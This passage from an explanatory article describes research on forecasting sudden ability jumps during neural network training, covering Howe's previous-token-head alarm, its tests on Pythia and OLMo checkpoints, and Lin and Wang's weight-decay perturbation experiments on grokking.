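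But the rule depended on how fast the networks trained. In Howe's experiments, halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast of about 975 steps would have been far too short in both cases.

The relative timing changed much less. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm typically came after 84% of the time from the start of training to the jump. Howe therefore changed the forecast to

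1.11 × alarm step ≤ jump step ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

and tested it at a learning rate not used before. All five jumps came within this range.

The new forecast is more robust but much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts a jump between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range covers about three-quarters of the period in which all 30 original networks jumped, so the forecast would add little to a guess based on earlier runs with the same settings. Howe has no firm explanation for the 84% figure, and it may differ for other architectures or abilities.

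### A language that fools the alarm

The previous-token head gave no false alarms in the first language partly because it had no other use there. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depends on both the current token and the previous one. In that language, a previous-token head helps with prediction even if nothing is repeated.

The simple alarm failed this test, sounding on all ten networks that could not learn to copy, between steps 650 and 4,400. A combined alarm, which required both a previous-token head and the first signs of better copying at the same evaluation, sounded on none of them. Howe had set this rule before the test. On ten networks that did learn to copy, the combined alarm ranked the jumps perfectly and sounded a median of 1,900 steps before them.

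Good evidence supports the combined alarm, but only for one ability in very small networks. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which component forms first. Howe also points out that a developer of a large model usually has only one training run, with no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form.

### What public checkpoints can show

Howe also looked for the two heads in larger language models with public checkpoints. In five versions of Pythia, with 70 to 410 million weights, the previous-token score had reached about 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens of training, but the models still gained almost nothing from repetition. By the next checkpoint they had learned to copy. The previous-token head also formed before copying in two generations of OLMo, another family of models. At the first OLMo-2 checkpoint, after a billion tokens, it had formed but the model could not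 yet copy.

This is good evidence that the order holds outside artificial languages, but it doesn't show whether the jump comes earlier when the head forms earlier. All five Pythia models learned to copy at about the same point, around 2.1 billion tokens, so there were no differences in timing to predict. Each configuration had only one run, and no model was compared with a version that could not learn to copy. The checkpoints were also far apart. The next OLMo-2 checkpoint came after 21 billion tokens, so the lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

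The smallest Pythia model later lost much of this ability. Its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Even when a measure correctly predicts that an ability will appear, the model may later lose it.

### Intervention as a measurement

A researcher can also disturb the network and see how this affects the jump. Golwala did this with weight decay, but only when the distance ratio gave its signal. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Yiming Lin and Yuxuan Wang did it at hundreds of points along each plateau.

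At each point, they made ten copies of the network, including the state of its optimiser. They raised weight decay slightly in five copies and lowered it in the other five, by 0.05 to 0.25 from a baseline of 1.5 to 5. After 500 epochs they restored the original value and trained on. They then measured

shift = epoch of the jump with the change − epoch of the jump without it

so a negative shift means that the change brought the jump forward. The experiment covered 70 original runs on three tasks and 239,260 copies.

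Early in the plateau, the shifts had no clear pattern. Later they fell into order, with larger increases in weight decay bringing the jump further forward and larger decreases delaying it more. Some invented shifts show the difference:

| Change in weight decay | Shift after an early change | Shift after a late change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | +300 | −400 |
| +0.05 | −650 | −80 |
| −0.05 | −200 | +90 |
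| −0.25 | −450 | +420 |

The order appeared while test accuracy was still at chance level. This happened on all three tasks: modular addition, sparse parity, and parity matching, where a network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even.

Parity matching is the most interesting case because other measures gave so little warning. When Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to this task and computed it for four runs, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off early in training, and the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau. The ordered response appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, so the network was changing during the plateau in a way that these other measures did not detect.

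Lin and Wang also checked whether the changes in weight decay led to different solutions. They took the original and altered networks when each reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along a straight line between their weights. In parity matching, early changes often left a region of high loss between the two networks, which suggests that they had reached different solutions. After later changes this barrier almost disappeared, although the jump still moved. By then, weight decay mainly affected how soon the network generalised and had little effect on which solution it reached.

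This method reveals a hidden change, but it cannot predict the jump, because researchers can calculate a shift only after both the original network and its altered copy have jumped. It also takes a lot of computation, with 3,310 copies for a single parity-matching run. Lin and Wang applied strict criteria when selecting runs for the two parity tasks, but they used all 16 modular-addition runs and found the same pattern. A network that never generalises has no jump to shift, so the method cannot show whether its response would have become ordered too.
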